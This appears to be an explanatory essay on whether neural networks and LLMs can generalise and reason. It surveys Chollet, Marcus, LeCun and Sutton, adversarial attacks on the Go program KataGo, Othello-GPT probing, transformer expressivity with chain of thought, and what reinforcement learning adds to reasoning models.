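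Chollet relies on a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which proposes that humans are born with a few basic assumptions. They expect objects to hold together, to persist when out of sight and to affect one another only by contact, and they expect some things to be agents that pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as distance and inside versus outside. A test that required English or knowledge of cats would favour whoever had studied more, so Chollet built his own test, ARC, from coloured grids that require only these assumptions. He admitted that psychologists had not settled the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that such a test may measure a knack for one type of puzzle.

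### Smooth curves and exact programs

In a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that covers events up to 2025, Chollet explains why he expects deep networks to stay at the local level. A network is a long chain of simple, continuous transformations, so a small change in the input normally makes a small change in the output. Training bends the surface that these transformations define until it passes close to the examples, and the network's output for a new input is a point on the surface between them.

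This suits perception, where two photographs of the same beetle differ slightly in thousands of pixels but should get the same label. In arithmetic, by contrast, adding 1 to 4,998 changes one digit, while adding 1 to 4,999 changes all four. According to Chollet, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of written-out additions becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional mistakes, because it estimates the answer from similar sums instead of learning the exact procedure for carrying. With a great deal of data, a network can also learn to sort five numbers, but it will need retraining to sort ten, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

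He connects this with two kinds of abstraction. One is grouping things by overall resemblance, as when someone who has seen many beetles forms an idea of a typical one. The other is finding things with exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces them with one function. Chollet thinks that people constantly combine the two, and that deep learning provides only the first.

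The argument from smoothness is weaker than it looks. A continuous surface can be steep enough to act like a switch, and Chollet concedes that a network with enough parameters can embed discrete programs in such a surface. The argument therefore rests on his narrower claim that, for most exact procedures, the network would be unreasonably large or training would not find it. That claim needs experimental evidence, and his own examples mostly concern a network that answers in a single pass.

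Chollet's remedy is *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for a program that turns each example input into the right output. For ARC, he suggested starting with a small programming language whose basic operations express core knowledge, such as "find the objects" or "reflect this shape". The system would generate programs in this language, keep those that fit the examples, rank them by plausibility and run the top three on the new grid. It could save useful pieces of these programs for later tasks.

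The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three, but more than 15 billion sequences of six. A human programmer uses intuition to narrow the options to a handful, and Chollet proposes training a network to do the same. If the network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 729 sequences of six would remain.

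By Chollet's account, reasoning models partly depart from the deep learning he criticises, because they search through possible chains of thought, which he counts as one way of adapting to a task during the test. After seeing the ARC results of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, previewed in December 2024, he credited it with signs of "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He added that it used far too much computing power to count as efficient.

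### Where Chollet and Marcus part

Marcus and Chollet both want hybrids of neural networks and explicit programs, but for different reasons. Marcus thinks that reliable reasoning needs variables and operations over them, while Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require any particular mechanism. In 2019 Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but said someone would have to demonstrate this by measuring how efficiently those methods learn.

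An ordinary sorting program meets Marcus's standard but not Chollet's. It applies an operation over variables, which Marcus's even-number network failed to do, and so works on any list. By Chollet's standard it shows no generalisation, because its programmer removed all the uncertainty in advance. Conversely, a pure neural network that learned new tasks as quickly as a person would satisfy Chollet, whatever its internal workings. Chollet's standard is easier to test by observing a system's behaviour, but Marcus's would better explain why the system succeeds.

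### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and remove any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but had no access to its weights.

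The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help.

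KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The new versions beat the original adversary easily, but lost many games after researchers trained the adversary further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution made the program judge groups too locally.

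| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder but did not stop them. The successful attacks were mostly variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and even an amateur can defend virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. This is good evidence that KataGo, as of May 2024, had learned to handle particular rings but had not learned to tell in general when a ring is in danger.

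People also have blind spots that an opponent can study and exploit. Someone who could play endless games against a frozen copy of a human champion would probably find a habit that loses games. A real champion would notice after a few defeats and change tactics, while the copy of KataGo could not learn between games. That makes the comparison unfair to KataGo, but for Chollet the inability to learn is the problem. Human blind spots also do not explain why amateurs can handle positions that defeat a program far stronger than they are. However, KataGo was trained on only one game, so its weakness is only indirect evidence about systems with broader training.

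### How much less data people need

Some people who built these systems also say that they generalise poorly. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that a model could do well on hard tests yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

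Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models are like the first student, but an even more extreme case.

One explanation is that people inherit much of their knowledge through evolution. Sutskever found this plausible for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. He found it much less plausible for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped, and suspected that people have a better learning method. He took human learning as proof that such a method exists but, unlike Marcus, did not conclude that networks need symbols. He said he had ideas about the method that he could not discuss.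 He offered no measurements, and his company stands to benefit if people believe the field needs new ideas.

Chollet's textbook says that gradient descent needs "many orders of magnitude more data than humans", but gives no figure. Driving allows a rough comparison. In 2019 Chollet cited a finding that 30 million driving situations were too few for a network to learn to drive purely by imitation. Sutskever, crediting LeCun, said that a teenager learns in about ten hours. At one situation per second, ten hours comes to 36,000 situations, so the network had over 800 times as much practice and still fell short. But the teenager already has years of experience of seeing and moving, and Sutskever recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive.

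An LLM that picks up a new task from three examples in its prompt looks as efficient as a person if we count only those examples, but extremely inefficient if we also count the text it trained on. Chollet's formula counts whatever part of that training is relevant to the task. In his textbook, he argued that such a model is usually retrieving a procedure it had already memorised, in which case it has learned very little from the three examples.

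## LeCun: the limits of learning from one kind of data

Yann LeCun attributes the teenager's quick progress in learning to drive to years of watching and handling things, which a language model has not had. He thinks the problem is the data, which for language models is mostly text, and the goal of predicting the next token, rather than neural networks themselves. If he is right, premise 1 of the critics' argument applies only to networks trained in one particular way, so the conclusion about neural networks in general does not follow.

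### Why text might not be enough

Writers rarely state what every reader knows, such as that you can pull a box with a string but can't push it with one. In his talks, LeCun also makes a rough comparison of how much data children and large language models receive. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁴ bytes. The training text of a large language model is about the same size, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

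This comparison is weaker than it seems, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a byte of it may hold far less new information than a byte of text. Text also contains the conclusions of people who did watch the world. LeCun's argument about action is better. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature on world models, quotes him as unable to imagine a truly intelligent agent that cannot foresee the consequences of its actions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it first. The feature also quotes a sceptic, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks people now use "world model" to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody yet knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

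### Predicting in an abstract space

LeCun has long argued against training networks to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, most recently in a September 2026 lecture reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. One difficulty is that several different frames could often come next. Suppose a ball on a ridge rolls to −1 or to +1 equally often, and a network learns by reducing its squared error. If it always predicts +1, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. If it predicts 0, the error is always 1. So training pushes the network towards 0, where the ball never ends up. In a video, this kind of averaging produces a blur. A language model avoids the problem by giving each possible token its own probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame.

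LeCun's alternative, which he set out in a 2022 paper, is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Let x be what a robot's camera shows now and y what it shows a moment later. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and the robot's action a and outputs a guess at s(y). Training adjusts the networks to reduce

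error = ‖predictor(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists. Nothing has to draw the next picture. If leaves flutter unpredictably behind the robot, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving them out. Where several outcomes are possible, the designer can give the predictor an extra input that selects one of them.

However, the system can reduce the prediction error to zero without learning anything if its encoder gives every picture the same list of numbers. Designers need a constraint to rule this out. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) requires the lists for different pictures to spread out evenly in all directions, which identical lists can't do. To plan, the system runs many possible actions through the predictor and compares the predicted results with the goal.

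The blur is no longer much of an argument against generating pictures. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, refines random noise into one sharp, plausible picture instead of averaging over all the plausible ones. LeCun's remaining argument is plausible but concerns only efficiency: a model that has to get every leaf right uses capacity on details that do not matter for acting.

### What the approach has achieved so far

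LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. AMI has shown little that would let anyone check this view. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), summarizing a TechCrunch report, quotes AMI vice-president Michael Rabbat as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products in public.

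Randall Balestriero, who also wrote a 2021 paper on extrapolation with LeCun, compared LeWAM with earlier JEPAs at planning from camera images. LeWAM raised the success rate from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on tasks with many steps. It also planned 32 times faster, but it still failed at more than half of the long tasks. At imitating demonstrations, in simulation and on real robots, Balestriero found LeWAM "competitive with established methods", which does not show that those methods are a dead end.

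### Sutton: imitation without consequences

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", also thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point. But he wants systems that act in the world and learn from what happens, while LeCun wants systems that watch it. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that an LLM learns from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". That teaches it to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

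Sutton treats the next token as an action, because it is what the model should say. The consequence of that action is how the world responds, and an LLM's training text contains no such response. So nothing makes one answer better than another, and the model cannot find out in ordinary use that it was wrong. Sutton's design has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. All four keep learning for as long as the system runs. He thinks they have to, because the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance. For example, a new employee must learn what a particular client likes, and knowing what the average client likes doesn't help with that.

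Patel objected that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, which looks like having a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting. Patel also said that people imitate, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process the meat safely. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels.

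Sutton also agrees with Marcus that deep learning generalises badly, and he blames the learning method. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network is trained on, but nothing in the method favours a solution that carries over to new ones. When a network does generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

Sutton's complaint about missing consequences fits plain text prediction better than it fits reasoning models, which are rewarded for correct answers during training. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel went further and described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that work as Sutton wants. Sutton's point about learning on the job still holds, because rewards during training do not let a model keep learning if its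 weights stay fixed once people start using it. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now considers LLMs roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Othello-GPT: a board learned from lists of moves

LeCun and Sutton both doubt that predicting a sequence teaches a network about whatever produced it. Researchers can test this when they know exactly what produced the sequence, as they do with a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

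In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in the order of play, with no board and no rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. The error rate was still 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

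To look for a board inside the network, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes Othello-GPT's activations and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same method on an untrained network. They also altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

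A probe that is itself a network might work out the board on its own, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this concern with a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations. Its accuracy was about 75 percent when they labelled the discs black and white, but 99.6 percent when they labelled them "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Another concern is that one can guess much of the board while ignoring the colour changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured the accuracy of such guessing and found that the linear probe closed 92 percent of the gap between that accuracy and a perfect score.

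So a network can recover a hidden board from a single kind of data. But it does not always rely on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Its accuracy also depends on the training games. A version that Li and colleagues trained on a much smaller set of championship games picked illegal moves 5 percent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that this version may treat a move as legal after one opening and as illegal after another that leads to the same board.

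### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a harder test. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then asked whether the network had picked up Newton's law of gravitation,

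F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance r between them. For this they trained the network further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A program then searched for the formula that best described the predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One contained only a mass and no distance at all.

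A planet's mass hardly affects its own path, so the network could not have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training examples, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and its predictions yielded Newton's law. This shows the task was possible, though the control started with quantities the network had to infer.

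Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could see. Linear probes then gave these fits:

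| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of the planet's positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it had to work from the planet's current motion, and forces appeared in its calculations. The long-history version made better long-range predictions, so accurate prediction alone did not favor Newton's approach.

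This reply shows that transformers can represent the forces, but Liu and colleagues chose the two-position limit because they already knew the physics. Finding forces with a probe is also a weaker result than showing that the network can apply them to a new task. A bigger problem for LeCun's argument is that the orbit network was trained on positions in space rather than text, and a change of design led it to represent the forces without another kind of data. The experiment supports his criticism of the training goal better than his criticism of language.

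The further tests also showed that sequence prediction can teach a model something useful. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which Othello player had more discs on the board. A transformer that had first been trained to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from scratch.

### Training on several kinds of data

Many current models learn from more than text, so LeCun's objection to text does not apply to them directly. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, is a single model trained from the start on text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs reports that it beats specialised models at reconstructing a scene in 3D from photographs. Learning from several kinds of data together may explain this result, but so may Atlas's size or the total amount of its data. Separating these explanations would require training the same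 model with one kind of data left out.

Controlling a robot is a more direct test of whether knowledge from text and images carries over to action. "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This suggests that such models do learn something usable about the physical world, although a 39% failure rate in simulation is far too high for a robot in a home.

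Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that the models are slow between commands. So far, the ability that transfers from language models to robots is mainly choosing what to do next, while the ability to move still comes from training on movement, much as LeCun would expect.

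Even there, a missing kind of data has sometimes mattered less than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. After people demonstrated the tasks by remote control, robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned both from camera images alone, so more data of the same kind was enough for those two tasks.

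## The case that deep networks can become general reasoners

People who expect deep networks to become general reasoners often argue by analogy with the brain. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, Ilya Sutskever said he was sure that AI would one day do everything people can, because the brain is a biological computer and a digital computer ought to be able to do the same. Geoffrey Hinton has worked since the 1970s from a similar premise, that if brains learn by changing the strength of connections between neurons, a machine that does the same might learn whatever a brain can.

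Critics accept that some network can reason, since people do, but they deny that we can infer much from this about a transformer that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent. Brains start with evolved structure, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether they use anything like back-propagation. Neurons might also implement variables, in which case the brain would be an example of the design Marcus wants. The brain is therefore evidence against the claim that networks can't reason in principle, which hardly anyone makes, but only weak evidence against the claim about present methods. Sutskever himself thinks present networks generalise far worse than people.

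### The Bitter Lesson

A second argument comes from the history of the field. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make it sensible to build in what experts know. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so within a few years a simpler method can use far more of it.

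Sutton's examples range from chess to vision. The program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then stops helping and eventually gets in the way. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, meaning search and learning, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry. This directly challenges Marcus and Chollet, who both want to build in more.

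Their best answer is that Sutton's lesson isn't about neural networks. Sutton gives search and learning equal weight, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo both searched through explicit moves, which is symbol manipulation. He also notes that vision networks kept convolution, which is a built-in bias. His examples are all tasks with a clear measure of success, which may be why the economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson holds for. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that LLMs could be the next methods to be overtaken, as the lesson predicts, because they depend so heavily on the human knowledge in their training text.

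The history is good evidence against writing facts about chess or phonemes into a program, but weaker evidence against building in an operation such as binding a value to a variable, because that is closer to a general method than to expert knowledge.

### The pressure to predict, and failures that went away

Sutskever's best-known argument for LLMs, from 2023, uses the example of predicting the murderer's name when the detective reveals it on the last page of a novel. A network that has learned only which names are common will usually predict the wrong one, while a network that can follow the clues will do better. Training favours whatever reduces prediction error, so with enough text that takes reasoning to predict, it should favour reasoning. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board suggests that something like this does happen.

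But training favours anything that reduces the error, including shortcuts. A network trained to predict the murderer in a detective story might learn that it is seldom the first suspect. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly, but they found nothing in it that they could recognise as Newton's law. So training a network to predict pushes it to learn the reasoning only when there is no easier way to be as accurate.

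Defenders can also point to failures, such as GPT-2's miscounted frogs, that critics considered fundamental and that later disappeared. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a test he thought would require common sense. In one question, the test-taker must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019, language models were getting about 90 percent of such questions right. Critics replied that the questions contained statistical clues, and that fixing a failure doesn't fix its cause. For example, KataGo's developers fixed one ring attack, but new variants still won. Past failures can't settle the dispute, because they don't show which of today's failures will last.

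In one case mathematicians have shown that a failure really is fundamental, assuming some widely believed conjectures. Models got around it anyway.

### What a transformer can compute

An LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. It can perform many operations in parallel within each layer, but only a limited number in sequence.

Tracking five cups through 1,000 shuffles is a task for a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Here the states are the 120 possible arrangements of the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately can't simulate every such machine on inputs of arbitrary length. It also can't always tell whether a route exists through a network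 of one-way streets. Whatever its weights, it can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes.

A chain of thought removes the bottleneck because the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle and read it back. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer starts each step from the state it has just written, uses attention to fetch the next input, and looks up the new state in a later layer. They extend this to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step the transformer writes what changed in the machine's memory, and it reads a memory location by finding the most recent change there.

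How much this adds depends on the number of steps:

| Steps written for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little more, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | About 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Find routes through one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

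The proofs of what chains of thought can do assume an idealised form of attention, a small change to the usual design, and numerical precision that grows slightly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal also say that very long chains would probably be impractical with a large model. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a related result, that transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can solve serial problems when given a chain of thought.

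These results concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights themselves, and they warn that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. Marcus's even-number network likewise failed to learn a function it could represent. The negative results also apply to learning, since no training can produce a function that no weights can compute. Defenders who rely on the positive results must separately explain how training finds suitable weights.

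### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar problem

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, offer an account of how a model can solve a new kind of problem using steps that each come from the training distribution. For example, a model that has seen translations from English to French and from French to German, but none from English to German, can still translate "cat" by writing "chat" and then "Katze".

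The proof starts from the fact that if the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, and everything the model wrote before that step was correct. The first mistake therefore always happens in a kind of situation that training covered. So the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, each measured when all earlier steps are correct. If the first translation fails 3 percent of the time, and the second fails 2 percent of the time after a correct first one, the pair fails at most 5 percent of the time.

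The chance of failure rises quickly as chains get longer. With a 1 percent error rate per step, a ten-step chain fails at most 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and never corrected, it fails 9.6 percent of the time, and a 100-step chain fails 63 percent of the time. To keep a 100-step chain below 10 percent, the model needs an error rate of about 0.1 percent per step. The part of the error that comes from having too few examples grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of steps, because the same network learns every step. A chain four times as long only doubles that part.

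Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The task was to apply a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. They trained some versions to write the intermediate strings and others to give only the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
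|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step problems, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step problems, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The second row is impressive for a model that had never trained on more than three operations at a time. A model trained on a mixture of one, three and five steps also got 87 percent of nine-step problems right when it had seen "reverse" only in one-step problems.

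The first row matters more to critics. A model that gets 91.8 percent of three-step problems right makes an error on about 2.8 percent of steps. At that rate it should get 77 percent of nine-step problems right, but it got only 22 percent. The steps must have become harder as the problems grew, probably because each prompt listed more operations than any single-step example had. Liang and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to their formula that rises as the steps differ more from the training steps. The critics' first premise then applies to single steps instead of whole problems. This helps the defenders, because far fewer steps than problems are unfamiliar. But someone still has to know how to divide the problem into steps, and in these experiments the researchers divided it for the model.

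### Chaining fragments of the training data

Ordinary training text is seldom divided so neatly. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) conclude that a model can learn reusable steps just by predicting the next token when that token depends only on a short stretch of recent text. Pieces of reasoning from different documents then fit together wherever they share such a stretch.

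This saves data because a chain of reasoning can have far fewer links than complete routes. With ten stages and three possible states at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes but only nine links between one stage and the next, or 81 in all. Nine well-chosen routes cover every link, and a model that has learned the links from those nine can follow the other 59,040 without having seen them. In Nadgir and colleagues' experiments, the number of training examples a transformer needed grew in proportion to the number of links. Some transformers learned over 95 percent of the routes after training on as few as one in a hundred billion.

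They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

One version wrote out the current equation after every operation: −4(2x + 13) = −132, then 2x + 13 = 33, then 2x = 20, then x = 10. Each line follows from the one above, so the model can ignore everything earlier. This version got 97.3 percent right. Another version named the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides") but never wrote the resulting equation. It got 58.7 percent, about the same as the 56.4 percent for a version that gave the answer with no steps. Writing more text therefore didn't help unless it included the intermediate equations.

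Larger models seem to reason this way too. When Nadgir and colleagues let two larger Qwen models see only the question and roughly the latest tenth of their own reasoning, the models kept about 90 percent of their usual accuracy on grade-school word problems and 80 percent on a harder mathematics test.

Critics can also find a good deal of support in the same experiments. The accurate equation solver declined noticeably on problems with more than 12 operations, the longest in its training data. It was also brittle when the researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random but legitimate one. It often carried an error forward instead of noticing and undoing the change. At the highest rate of interference, it gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 from the version that never wrote the equation.

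Another test, by Nadgir and colleagues, bears on Sutskever's argument about prediction. They disguised the links with a fixed code that changed from one block of text to the next. A learner that worked out the code would have needed no more examples than before. The transformers needed many more, roughly the number expected from the disguised links, so they had learned the surface fragments and missed the simpler structure underneath. A model can go well beyond its examples by chaining fragments, but this works best when someone has already written the steps in a form that can be chained.

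### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Reasoning models also learn from chains that nobody wrote for them. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. In a common method called GRPO, each attempt then gets a score:

score = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every score is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns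 nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, over 99 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

This suggests that the method can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart.

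This result is plausible. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise that success rate to 60 percent while reducing the rate on another problem from 1 percent to zero. Lucky guesses could also have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

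The changes that training makes can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. Sharpening in the plainest sense, making the base model favour its own most likely solutions, gave no consistent gain on these problems. The trained model chose a few tokens that the base model usually would not.

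Defenders have stronger evidence from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings and then used reinforcement learning on pairs of them. The model learned to combine pairs it had not seen together, handled longer combinations, and applied the skill to a different task whose basic operations it knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that a model simplifying logic circuits learned to merge several steps into one. Within 16 attempts, it could reach solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

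Other experiments had the opposite result. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or in a random mixture of the two. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the models taught both methods used the right one for each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Those taught only one levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent and never developed the other. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

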